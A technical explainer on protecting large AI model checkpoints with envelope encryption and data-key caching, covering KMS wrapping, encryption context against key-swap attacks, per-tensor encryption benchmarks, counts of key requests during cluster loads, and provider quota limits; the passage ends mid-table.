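# Envelope encryption and data-key caching for large model checkpoints

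## How envelope encryption protects a checkpoint

Envelope encryption protects stored data with two layers of keys. One key encrypts the data, and a second key encrypts the first. The encrypted key can then be stored next to the encrypted data on an ordinary disk. The second key stays inside a guarded service, so anyone who wants to read the data has to ask that service to decrypt the first key. Google applies this method by default to content its cloud customers store, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*. A company that trains large AI models can apply it to the files that contain a model's weights.

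For most data, the request to the service adds little overhead. Large models can require many more requests, because thousands of machines may load the same model at once and each may need a key for each of the model's many files. One way to reduce these requests is data-key caching, in which a machine keeps a recovered key in memory and reuses it. However, this leaves usable keys in memory for longer.

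### The checkpoint and its data keys

A checkpoint is the saved state of a model. It contains the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint saved during training often also contains the optimizer state, the extra numbers needed to resume the run. Large checkpoints run to hundreds of gigabytes, and software usually splits them into many files. For example, an 800 GB checkpoint might be stored as 1,000 files of 800 MB each. Anyone who copies all of those files in readable form has a copy of the model.

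The natural tool for files of this size is symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The most widely used modern cipher of this kind is AES-GCM (the Advanced Encryption Standard in Galois/Counter Mode). It provides authenticated encryption: besides the ciphertext it produces a tag, a short value that the reader checks during decryption. If someone has altered even one bit of the ciphertext, the check fails and the reader gets an error instead of damaged weights. A post on the AWS security blog (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) writes the operation as

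(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, AAD, P)

where K is the key, here 256 bits long, and P is the plaintext. C is the ciphertext and T the tag. IV, the initialization vector, is a value of usually 96 bits that must never repeat under the same key. AAD stands for additional authenticated data, text that stays readable but that the tag covers all the same.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most 68.72 GB at a time because its internal counter allows only 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes. An 800 GB checkpoint would therefore need at least twelve encryptions even if it were a single file. With random IVs, each key is also limited to 2³² encryptions. Using a new key for every 800 MB file stays far below both limits, and Google Cloud recommends generating a new key each time an application writes data.

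The key that encrypts a file is called its data key, or data encryption key (DEK). It is only 32 bytes long, but anyone who has it can decrypt the whole file, so protecting the 800 MB of data now means protecting the key.

### The key service, and why the weights stay out of it

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a physical device that stores keys and computes with them inside its own casing. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes HSMs as resistant to intrusion and built to show tampering. A key management service, or KMS, is a network service that encrypts and decrypts keys for callers whose credentials allow it. Examples are Amazon's AWS KMS and Google's Cloud KMS.

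Cloud KMS customers choose software or hardware protection for each key, so a KMS key is not always kept in an HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* states that key material stays within the system's boundary, and that hardware-protected keys are used only in HSMs validated to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules.

Encrypting a checkpoint directly in the KMS, without data keys, is impractical because each call can encrypt only a small amount of data. AWS's `Encrypt` accepts at most 4,096 bytes per call for a symmetric key. Google Cloud KMS accepts 64 KiB for software-protected keys, but for HSM keys its `rawEncrypt` call limits the plaintext and additional authenticated data to 8 KiB combined. An 800 GB checkpoint would therefore take about 195 million calls on AWS. On Google Cloud, it would take about 12 million with a software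 key or at least 98 million with an HSM key. With either provider, all the weights would also have to be sent to the KMS and back.

The caps are deliberate. Google built Cloud KMS to manage the keys that encrypt other keys, a job that needs only small inputs. AWS's *Encrypt*, a companion page on the service's internals, ties the 4 KB cap to the low latency that AWS wants from its HSMs. According to the same page, the KMS server handles a call by sending the caller's bytes and the customer's key, which it has only in encrypted form, to any available HSM in the region. The HSM decrypts the customer's key internally, draws a random number, derives a fresh 256-bit key from the two, and encrypts the caller's bytes with the derived key. The derivation takes one pass of a keyed hash function and allows the customer's key to be used for far more than 2³² encryptions.

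Wrapping a key means encrypting it under another key, and unwrapping it means decrypting it. A key used only for this purpose is a wrapping key, or key encryption key (KEK). The topmost wrapping key is the root key, which never leaves the HSM or KMS in usable form. Some systems put further wrapping keys between the root key and the data keys, but in the simplest arrangement the root key wraps the data keys directly. For each 800 MB file, the KMS then handles only a 32-byte key, a 25-millionth of the file's size, while the host (the machine that saves or loads the file) does the bulk encryption.

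### Writing a file and reading it back

On AWS, the write path for one file of the checkpoint goes as follows.

1. The host asks the KMS for a new data key and names the root key that should protect it.
2. The KMS generates the data key and returns it in two forms, one in plaintext and one wrapped under the root key.
3. The host encrypts the file locally with the plaintext data key.
4. The host stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted file.
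5. The host erases the plaintext data key from its memory.

In formulas, with the IV and tag left out:

C = Enc(DEK, weights)
W = Wrap(KEK, DEK)

Storage receives C and W. To read the file, a host fetches both and sends W to the KMS. The KMS checks the host's credentials, unwraps the key and returns it. The host then decrypts the file, and should erase the data key again:

DEK = Unwrap(KEK, W)
weights = Dec(DEK, C)

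Enc and Dec run on the host, as fast as its processors allow. Wrap and Unwrap run only in the KMS, because nothing else has the KEK. A checkpoint of 1,000 files has 1,000 data keys and 1,000 wrapped copies, and one KEK can wrap all the data keys.

Google's version differs in the first two steps. The host, rather than the service, generates the data key, then sends it to Cloud KMS for wrapping. AWS's *Generate data keys* also describes a call that returns only the wrapped copy of a key. A coordinating machine could use this call to prepare 1,000 wrapped keys for a checkpoint without ever having a usable one.

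The wrapped key cannot be decrypted without the KEK, so implementations store it wherever is convenient. Amazon's storage service, S3, can put it in the file's metadata. Tink, Google's cryptography library, attaches it to the ciphertext, according to Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*.

Erasing the plaintext key is the weakest step, because nothing outside the host enforces it. AWS tells programmers to remove the key from memory as soon as possible, but AWS KMS does not store or track data keys after returning them, so it cannot detect whether a host has erased one. After one successful unwrap, a host can read that file for as long as it keeps the data key and a copy of C, even if an administrator later withdraws the host's permission to use the KMS.

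Dependence on the KEK also creates a risk for the owner. If someone destroys the root key, all 1,000 wrapped keys become useless, and the checkpoint is lost unless a plaintext copy or an unwrapped data key survives.

### Tying a wrapped key to its file

The formulas so far don't tie a wrapped key to a particular file. The KMS receives a short blob, checks that the caller may use the KEK, and unwraps the key. An attacker who can write to storage but has no access to any key can exploit this.

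Google Cloud's *Additional authenticated data* describes a diary application that encrypts users' entries and decrypts them on request. Mallory copies Alice's encrypted entry into the place reserved for Mallory's entries and asks to read it. Because the entry is stored where Mallory's entries belong, the application decrypts and displays it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack because Mallory gets the application to use decryption authority that Mallory lacks. The same attack can work on a service that loads models for two teams and is allowed to unwrap both teams' keys. A member of one team could copy the other team's files, including the wrapped keys, into their own team's folder and ask the service to load them.

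A second form of the attack targets integrity. Suppose storage contains two encrypted files with their wrapped keys, (C₁, W₁) and (C₂, W₂), both under the same KEK. The attacker overwrites the first pair with the second, which might belong to an older checkpoint with a known flaw. The host unwraps W₂ and decrypts C₂. The tag verifies because the key and ciphertext belong together, so the host loads the wrong weights without an error. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, lists swaps of this kind against programs that keep wrapped keys in outside storage.

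The defense is an encryption context, a set of readable labels that the host supplies when it wraps the key and must supply again to unwrap it.

W = Wrap(KEK, DEK, context)
DEK = Unwrap(KEK, W, context)

The KMS passes the context to AES-GCM as additional authenticated data, so the tag on the wrapped key also covers the context. For a checkpoint, the context might name the training run, the step and the file number. To read file 17 of step 40,000, a host sends those labels with the wrapped key it found in storage. If the wrapped key came from another file, the tag does not match and the host gets an error. AWS KMS requires the context to match exactly, including case.

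The context is not secret. AWS warns that it appears in readable form in its audit logs, which helps in working out later which file a host asked to open. Google's audit logs leave it out. One option Google Cloud describes is to use the file's path and name as the context. A program can reconstruct these without storing anything, and decryption fails if anyone moves the file. This protects well against the diary attack but is awkward for checkpoints, which teams often copy between storage locations. Labels for run, step and file number still match after a move. If the context is only a path, and each new checkpoint overwrites the last at that path, an attacker can also restore an old file together with its old wrapped key, and the context will match.

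The protection also depends on where the host gets the context. If the loading program reads the expected labels from a metadata file next to the checkpoint, an attacker who can replace the checkpoint can replace the labels too. Trail of Bits points out this risk and a more serious one. An attacker with permission to encrypt under the KMS root key can wrap their own data key with the correct context and get the host to load weights they chose. Permission to wrap should therefore be granted as carefully as permission to unwrap, even though wrapping alone doesn't expose any data.

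AES-GCM has another weakness. A valid tag shows that nobody without the key altered the ciphertext, but not that only one key can decrypt it. Someone who chooses two keys in advance can construct a ciphertext that decrypts without error under either key, to different contents. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (December 2025) disclosed that this affected its encryption libraries in six programming languages when users kept the wrapped key in a separate file, where an attacker could replace it. New versions bind the wrapped key to the ciphertext, which is called key commitment. The attack needs a specially built ciphertext, so an outsider cannot use it against an honest checkpoint, and it matters more when the person who writes the file is not trusted.

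### Who ends up with the data key

In the read path described above, the host loading the model decrypts the checkpoint. Often the storage service does this instead, so the data key goes to the service rather than the host.

In server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts and decrypts the files. According to AWS documentation, when a host requests a file, S3 sends the wrapped key to AWS KMS, receives the plaintext data key, decrypts the file, and discards the key as soon as possible. The host receives the plaintext weights over an encrypted connection but never receives the data key. It still needs permission to decrypt with the KMS key, or S3 will not serve the file.

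In client-side encryption, the host receives ciphertext and decrypts it, so the host needs the data key. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes a library that works this way, with a unique 256-bit data key for each stored file. S3 stores the ciphertext and the wrapped key but cannot decrypt either. The loading program does more work, but the owner doesn't have to trust the storage service as much.

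After a server-side download, the copy on the host's disk is plaintext unless something else encrypts that disk. The copy is still ciphertext after a client-side download, so a thief can't read it until some host unwraps its key.

Commercial training services now let customers supply the root key. Amazon's SageMaker AI does this on the server side for its multi-turn reinforcement learning jobs, which fine-tune a model through extended interactions. According to AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, the customer's key covers the trained output and the resumable checkpoints, and the encryption context contains the job's identifier. A job that resumes from an earlier job's checkpoint therefore needs a separate, read-only permission that specifies the earlier job's identifier. The service doesn't cache data keys, so each S3 read or write requires its own KMS call.

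Fireworks AI's *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* describes how the company, which fine-tunes and runs models for customers, encrypts files before they reach the storage service. The customer creates a root key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and permits Fireworks only to encrypt and decrypt with it. Fireworks generates a 256-bit data key for each dataset or checkpoint, wraps it under the root key, and uses the data key to encrypt the files with AES-GCM. The customer controls the root key, but Fireworks has the data key whenever it reads or writes the files, and keeps it unwrapped for about five minutes.

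The product covers less than its name suggests. It applies to datasets and intermediate checkpoints from LoRA jobs, which train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. It does not cover full-parameter training or the final weights, which for many customers will be the thing most worth stealing. Fireworks lists encryption of the final weights as coming soon.

### A data key for every tensor

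A model file can be encrypted one tensor at a time. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each tensor its own data key and stores the whole envelope inside the model file.

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, a widely used file format from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the file as a single block would prevent this, so CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor separately and leaves the header readable, protected by a digital signature. A master key wraps the data keys. The wrapped keys are stored in the header with the IVs and tags, so every encrypted tensor keeps its original size and position. This adds about a quarter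 of a kilobyte of metadata per tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The readable header also discloses the model's architecture to anyone with the file, which some developers would want to keep private.

In the standard read path, the key service unwraps the data keys. In this design, it checks the access policy in the header and, if the check passes, sends the master key to the loading program, which unwraps the data keys locally. One key retrieval can then replace 707, but the host ends up with a key that gives access to every tensor in the file. The master key wraps the data keys as a root key would, but it lacks a root key's main protection, which is staying inside the key service.

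Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of six Qwen3 models, plain and fully encrypted, in two common programs for running models, Transformers and vLLM. Four of the six show the pattern:

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
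| Qwen3-14B | 9.6 s | 50.2 s | 3.1 s | 61.9 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

The paper reports that encryption makes loading in vLLM about eight times slower on average, but its measurements range from six to twenty times. Encrypted loading times are similar in both programs, which suggests that the CryptoTensors library limits loading speed and that the slowdown ratio depends mostly on how fast the unencrypted loader was. Once loaded, models ran at nearly the same speed as without encryption.

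Decryption accounts for very little of the delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Nearly all the rest went to copying the encrypted data into a new buffer and converting the result into a Python object. Decryption alone ran at between 5 and 6 GB per second, so an 800 MB file would take about 0.15 seconds to decrypt but about a second to go through the full routine. Zhu and colleagues built the library as a small modification of the Safetensors code and identify the extra copying as something to remove.

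The ratios probably overstate the overhead for a cluster, too. The test server stored its models on a mechanical hard disk, which delivers a few hundred megabytes per second at best, yet vLLM loaded the unencrypted 32-billion-parameter model, about 61 GiB, in 7.6 seconds. Most of that data almost certainly came from main memory, where earlier runs had left it. A host that fetches a checkpoint over a network for the first time spends longer on the transfer, so decryption adds proportionally less. Waiting for keys could add to the overhead, but Zhu and colleagues give no timings for requests to a remote key service, and their figures mainly measure decryption on the host.

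### What the encryption stops

How much an attacker gets depends on which machine or credential they control, and in some cases on which side does the decrypting.

| The attacker has | Server-side encryption yields | Client-side encryption yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A disk stolen from the storage service | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Access to storage, but not to the key | An error | Ciphertext |
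| Files copied from a host's disk after download | Plaintext, unless the disk has its own encryption | Ciphertext, if the host decrypts only in memory |
| Control of the storage service as it serves files | Plaintext and data keys | Ciphertext |
| Credentials for both storage and the key | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Control of a host that has loaded the model | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights, and any data key still in memory |

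The scheme works against the first two attackers. Stolen disks and leaked storage passwords are common ways to lose data, but neither is enough to recover the weights. The owner can concentrate on one permission, the right to unwrap data keys with the root key, and the KMS log records each use of it.

An attacker who steals credentials for both the storage and the key can decrypt the checkpoint, because the KMS cannot distinguish the attacker from the host. Using the stolen credentials still leaves entries in the log.

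The last row is a different kind of limit, because a processor can't run a model on ciphertext at any practical speed. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which fully encrypted inference on a model of about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, took several minutes per pass. Every host that trains or serves the model therefore holds its share of the weights in memory as plaintext for as long as the job runs. Fireworks AI tells its customers that their key controls access to data at rest, and that the training machines process that data unencrypted. An intruder on such a host can copy the weights straight from memory without the data key, the wrapped key or access to the KMS.

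## How many key requests a cluster makes when it loads a checkpoint

When a cluster loads a checkpoint, the number of requests to the KMS is the product of three factors:

requests = readers × files per reader × unwraps per file

A reader is a host that fetches checkpoint files from storage, and a file here is anything with its own data key. The last factor is the number of times the KMS unwraps a file's data key for one reader. This number is one if the host decrypts the file itself, but it can be much higher if the storage service decrypts it.

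The formula counts hosts because the GPUs in one host can share the data that the host reads. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports that when several copies of a model start on the same host, loading the model into main memory once and copying it to each GPU is much more efficient than reading storage again for each copy.

### When many hosts load at once

A training job reads its checkpoint whenever it restarts. Most large jobs train synchronously, so one failed GPU stops the whole job and every host reloads the last checkpoint. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). At that rate, a job on 2,000 hosts would restart about every five hours. For 100,000 GPUs, they put the time between failures at 18 minutes.

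Training runs on smaller clusters can be interrupted more often per server. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, where runs ended abnormally every 56 hours on average. That is about seven times per 1,000 servers per day, though the estimate is based on only 23 terminations. For comparison, Lablup cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, described in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs (roughly 2,000 servers), or about four per 1,000 servers per day.

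Engineers also stop jobs on purpose, sometimes more often than hardware failures do. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs that went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another job, on 1,000 GPUs, that needed 28 runs in ten days. Hardware failure rates therefore give only a minimum for how often a cluster loads a checkpoint.

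Inference fleets load checkpoints for other reasons. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four: first deployment, scaling up under load, bringing back a model that had given up its GPUs, and replacing a failed machine. Scaling up puts the most load on the key service because many hosts need the same model at once. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that starting one model on N servers means reading it N times. A host may still have a copy in memory from an earlier run, but in a production trace the paper cites, 20–46% of loads missed the host's cache, most often when one model was spreading across several servers.

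Some hosts get their weights without reading from storage, so they make no key requests. The Meta system restarts only the group of hosts that contains the failed machine, and those hosts copy the checkpoint from healthy peers. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that restores from a copy on the host after a software crash that leaves the machine intact.

Reinforcement learning would make the most key requests if it loaded weights from stored checkpoints, because the machines that generate training examples need new weights after every training step. Early systems passed the weights through a shared file system, which took tens of minutes, according to *Every Step Evolves* (2025). Newer systems send them directly. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB over the network to six inference engines after each step.

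### Checkpoint sizes, file counts and loading times

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has an 805 GB checkpoint. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has a checkpoint of about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Checkpoints saved during training are much larger per parameter because they include optimizer state and higher-precision numbers. The 102-billion-parameter model in the Lablup study wrote about 1.3 TB per save, or 13 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for DeepSeek's release.

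The software that saves a checkpoint determines how many files it is split into. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya et al., 2025) reports hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint in large training runs. TorchSnapshot, one of the libraries tested in that study, splits large objects into 512 MB files by default. Google's Orbax library aims for about 2 GiB per file (Gaffney, Li et al., 2026, *Orbax*). Released models tend to come in larger files. For example, nearly all of the weight files that DeepSeek published for V4-Pro are 13.9 GB each.

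Loading takes anywhere from under a minute to half an hour:

| Source | Hosts reading storage | What they loaded | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lablup | 60 | 102-billion-parameter model and training data | 33 min on average |
| Li and colleagues | 1,440 | Language model | 3 min 13 s |
| Li and colleagues | 384 | Multimodal model, much larger checkpoint | 10 min 12 s |
| Gaffney and colleagues | 2,048 | 70-billion-parameter model, 32 copies | 3 min 51 s |
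| Gaffney and colleagues | 64 | The same, with one copy read and sent to the other 31 | 47 s |

The Orbax test is the closest of these to a cluster of 2,000 hosts. Gaffney and colleagues attribute the slower result mainly to duplicate reads, and say that the number of requests can also become a bottleneck, even when little data moves. They ran the test on machines without accelerators, using a largely unproven communication library, and they expect sharing to help more on real hardware.

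Lablup measured an average read rate of 151 GB per second during restarts, about a fifth of what the storage system could deliver. At that rate, the hosts would have read about 300 TB in the 33 minutes of loading, over 200 times the size of the checkpoint, yet only about 200 GB per host ended up in memory. Either the hosts read much of the data repeatedly or the average covers only the busiest periods.

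### Four counts for one cluster

The example cluster used from here on has 2,000 hosts. They run 125 copies of a model, with 16 hosts per copy, and all load the same 800 GB checkpoint, stored as 1,000 files of 800 MB each. The checkpoint is close in size to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and the file size lies between the TorchSnapshot and Orbax settings. The arithmetic is the same whether the copies belong to an inference fleet or to a training job that runs many replicas in parallel.

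| Case | Readers × files per reader × unwraps per file | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) One key for the whole checkpoint, fetched once per host | 2,000 × 1 × 1 | 2,000 |
| (b) A key per file, each file read once per model copy | 2,000 × 62.5 × 1 | 125,000 |
| (c) A key per file, every host reads every file | 2,000 × 1,000 × 1 | 2,000,000 |
| (d) As in (b), but the storage service decrypts, in 8 MB ranges | 2,000 × 62.5 × 100 | 12,500,000 |

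All 1,000 files can share one data key, as in Fireworks AI's scheme, if each has its own IV. The lowest count, 2,000 requests, already assumes a small amount of caching, because each host keeps the key in memory while it works through its files. If hosts erased the key after each file and requested it again for the next, the total would go back up to 125,000.

In this case, each file has its own key and is read once per copy. The 16 hosts of a copy divide the files among them, so each host reads 62 or 63 files, about 50 GB in total. Training jobs load this way when they restart with the layout they had when they saved. Gossman and colleagues describe restores in which all processes read back their own files in parallel.

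The layout often changes between saving and loading, for example when a team fine-tunes a model on fewer machines. Gaffney and colleagues describe a matrix saved as a grid of 64 blocks, 16 down and 4 across, and loaded as 64 horizontal strips, each of which crosses four blocks. If every block were a file with its own key and every strip went to a different host, the 64 files would need 256 unwraps. The same mismatch across the whole checkpoint would raise the example cluster's count from 125,000 to 500,000.

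**Every host reads every file.** This happens whenever a complete model fits on one host, which newer hardware makes possible even at this size. In the FlashBoot experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran on a single host with four GPUs, each holding 217 GB. A cluster of 2,000 such hosts could run 2,000 copies, and each host would need all 1,000 files, which makes two million requests. Some badly written loaders also read the whole checkpoint on every host, then discard most of it.

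Large release files can have a similar effect. An 800 GB model split into 13.9 GB files has about 58 files. But if each of the 16 hosts that share a copy of the model needs a slice of every weight matrix, every host has to open all 58. The cluster then makes 116,000 requests, nearly as many as in case (b), although the files are 17 times larger.

### Server-side encryption and ranged reads

Programs often download large files in ranges, with each request fetching one part of the file. This can multiply the number of KMS calls under server-side encryption, because S3 discards the data key after use. Ranges need not add calls under client-side encryption, since a host can unwrap the file's data key once and use it for every range.

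AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* states that, without a bucket-level key, S3 calls AWS KMS for every request against a KMS-encrypted object. It does not mention ranged reads separately, but each one is a request against the object, so the rule should apply. AWS's *Request quotas* describes one `Decrypt` call per download, and a reader could take "download" to mean the whole file. An operator can check by reading one test file in ranges and counting the `Decrypt` entries in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.

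If the rule does apply, an 800 MB file read in 8 MB ranges causes 100 calls. The 125,000 file reads then cause 12.5 million calls, or 200 million if every host reads every file. The hosts never contact the KMS directly, so their logs would contain only ordinary downloads, but AWS still counts the calls toward the customer's request quota.

The 8 MB range is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In some of their tests, Gaffney and colleagues limited the smallest readable pieces of a checkpoint to about 32 MiB. Ranges of that size would reduce the total to 3 million. Lablup's hosts read from a network file system in requests that averaged 440 KB, and a loader that read S3 at that size would cause about 227 million calls.

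Several common setups avoid the problem. A bucket-level key removes most of the key requests, as a later section explains. AWS keeps this feature permanently on for reads and writes in S3 directory buckets. The S3 rule also doesn't apply to checkpoints on file systems such as NFS and Lustre. *PRISM* (Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's AI research clusters use these file systems for their working storage.

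### Why the number of bytes hardly matters

Cases (a), (b) and (d) move the same 100 TB of weights from storage to hosts, but their request counts differ by a factor of 6,250. The KMS does the same work to unwrap a 32-byte key whether that key decrypts a megabyte or a gigabyte. The data keys that the KMS returns in case (b) total 4 MB.

If the model doubled in size and the software still wrote 1,000 files, each file would be 1.6 GB. The first three counts would not change. The fourth would double because each file would contain twice as many 8 MB ranges.

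Reading fewer bytes may not reduce the number of key requests. In the example of the matrix loaded as strips, a host that needs a quarter of a block may have to read the whole block. Orbax can avoid this by storing blocks in smaller chunks, which cut one load of a 70-billion-parameter model from 45 seconds to 13. But each host still needs the data key for all four blocks, so the number of unwraps stays at 256.

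File size has a much larger effect, because it determines how many keys there are:

| File size | Files in 800 GB | Each file read once per copy | Every host reads every file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 MB (TorchSnapshot default) | 1,563 | 195,000 | 3.1 million |
| 800 MB (example cluster) | 1,000 | 125,000 | 2 million |
| 2 GiB (Orbax target) | 373 | 47,000 | 746,000 |
| 13.9 GB (DeepSeek-V4-Pro release) | 58 | 7,250 | 116,000 |

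These are round figures. TorchSnapshot, for instance, also writes small objects to files of their own, so its real count would be higher.

The number of key requests rises quickly if each key covers a unit smaller than a file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts (blocks of weights that the model uses selectively) in each of 61 layers, over 23,000 in all. With one KMS-wrapped key per expert, loading 125 copies of the model would take at least 2.9 million requests. CryptoTensors uses a master key to avoid making a separate request for each expert.

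### Bursts of loads, a trickle of saves

Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer requests than loading one. All copies of the model in a training job hold the same weights, so the cluster needs to write each file only once, and each file needs one new data key. Saving the example checkpoint therefore takes 1,000 requests, however many copies are running.

Saves also come at regular intervals. For jobs on about 100,000 GPUs, *PHOENIX* (2026) gives a typical interval of 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or roughly 33 minutes. Wan and colleagues cite similar practice. Lablup's job saved every 2.2 hours for most of its run, and each save took about 18 seconds. If it saved every 33 minutes, the example cluster would make about 43,000 requests a day, an average of one every two seconds. Even if all 1,000 requests for a save fell within 18 seconds, the rate would be only 56 per second.

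Loads are less frequent than saves, but each one makes many more requests. At Meta's interruption rate, the cluster would restart 4.6 times a day and make 575,000 requests a day if each copy reads each file once, or 9.2 million if every host reads every file. At the pace of the ByteDance job, which had 26 startups in 21 hours, the cluster would make over 3 million requests a day even if each copy reads each file once.

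These requests arrive in a few minutes. If the cluster loaded in 3 minutes 13 seconds, like ByteDance's 1,440 machines, the average rates would be:

- 650 requests per second with each file read once per copy
- 10,400 per second with every host reading every file
- 65,000 per second with S3 decrypting 8 MB ranges

The request rate is higher than average at first because the hosts start together. Gossman and colleagues found that each process reads its files one after another, which spreads out the later requests. But if every host ran eight loading processes, the first wave alone would be 16,000 requests. With a single key for the whole checkpoint, all 2,000 requests would come in that first wave.

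In a synchronous job, training can't resume until every host has finished loading. If one host waits an extra minute for a data key, the other 1,999 also wait an extra minute.

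## Request quotas, throttling and latency at the key service

Key services limit how many requests a customer can make per second or per minute. If a cluster asks for keys faster than that, the service can reject the excess requests and the hosts must retry them, so the limit sets a minimum time for loading a checkpoint. Default limits range from 25 to 100,000 unwraps per second, depending on the provider, the region and the type of root key.

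### What each provider allows

AWS KMS has one shared quota for cryptographic operations on symmetric keys, which applies to each account in each region. `Decrypt`, the call that unwraps a data key, draws on the same allowance as `Encrypt`, `GenerateDataKey` and several other calls. As of September 2026, AWS listed these defaults:

- 100,000 requests per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland
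- 20,000 in Ohio, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo, Frankfurt and London
- 10,000 in most other regions

Some worked examples on the same page still use older numbers, such as 10,000 for London. The AWS General Reference gives the same figure for London as the table and also lists Spain at 20,000.

Older quota figures still circulate because the limits have risen quickly. AWS (2018) raised the quota from 1,200 requests per second to 10,000 in the three largest regions and 5,500 elsewhere. By 2024 the limit in the largest regions was 50,000, which AWS (2024) doubled to 100,000. Customers can apply for a higher quota.

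A much lower limit applies if the customer keeps the root key in their own cluster of HSMs, an arrangement AWS calls a CloudHSM key store. Each store can handle 1,800 requests per second, and AWS will not raise this. The requests also count toward the account's ordinary quota, and if several accounts use keys in one store, they share its limit. AWS (2025) warns that requests may fail even below this limit when the HSM cluster is busy with other work.

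The limit is also 1,800 for an external key store, which keeps the root key on equipment outside AWS. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether this limit can change. AWS marks it as fixed in the quota table, but on the throttling page it tells customers to open a support case.

Google Cloud changed its system on February 16, 2026. It used to count operations and now counts tokens, which reflect how much processing each operation needs. Unwrapping a data key with a symmetric key costs 100 tokens, while decrypting with a 4,096-bit RSA key in an HSM costs 14,000. Google Cloud's *Quotas* gives these defaults for each project and region:

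| Root key | Default quota | Symmetric unwraps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 6,000,000 tokens per minute | 1,000 per second |
| HSM | 3,000,000 tokens per minute | 500 per second |
| External | 10,000 tokens per second | 100 per second |

The first two quotas are measured per minute, so a project can use a whole minute's allowance in a burst. They are also soft, meaning Google rejects requests over the limit only when the system lacks capacity. The external quota is hard, and Google rejects any request above it. For projects that existed before the change, Google based the initial limits on their earlier limits and usage, so their quotas may be quite different from those in the table.

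Microsoft sells two key services with different kinds of limit. In the shared one, Azure Key Vault, an RSA root key can wrap the data keys. Microsoft's *Azure subscription service limits* lists a maximum of 2,000 operations per 10 seconds, or 200 per second, on a 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM, for each vault in each region. The limit for a software key is 400 per second. Longer keys have much lower limits, such as 25 per second for a 4,096-bit HSM key. A customer can use several vaults, but the limit for a whole subscription is five times the limit for one vault.

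Azure Managed HSM gives the customer dedicated HSM capacity and has no quota on cryptographic operations, so the hardware sets the limit. Microsoft measured about 2,200 unwraps per second with a 256-bit AES key and 1,100 with a 2,048-bit RSA key. Those figures are for one partition, and each instance has three, so throughput can be up to three times as high when all are running. Microsoft considers it safe to plan for the throughput of two partitions, or of one if the customer needs a guaranteed rate.

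I would not lean hard on these measurements.

In May 2024, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* listed 9,000 AES unwraps per second, about four times the current figure. Microsoft measured the current figures with a single key under ideal conditions and recommends that customers run their own load tests.

### Whose quota a request uses

On AWS, calls to KMS from S3 and other AWS services count against the same customer quota as calls from the hosts, unless they use a key that AWS owns.

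A company may keep its root keys in a central security account and run its clusters in other accounts. AWS counts each request to use a key against the quota of the account that makes the request. Two clusters in separate accounts can therefore each make up to 100,000 requests per second in Oregon, even if they use the same root key.

Since February 2026, Google has instead counted all requests toward the project that contains the key, so every cluster that uses a central key project shares one quota. This includes requests from Google's own storage and database services, whose use of software keys Google didn't limit before the change. A team could get more capacity by dividing a checkpoint's files between root keys in two projects, and Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* suggests separate key projects for this reason.

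Because the quota is shared, a checkpoint load can also disrupt unrelated systems. If the example cluster uses up an AWS account's quota for 20 seconds, a database in the same account and region may be unable to unwrap its keys during that time.

### The minimum delay

If a load needs N unwraps and the service allows Q per second, the requests take at least N/Q seconds. For the example cluster, the default limits give:

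| Root key | Unwraps per second | (a) One key per host: 2,000 | (b) Each file read once per copy: 125,000 | (c) Every host reads every file: 2 million | (d) S3 decrypts 8 MB ranges: 12.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
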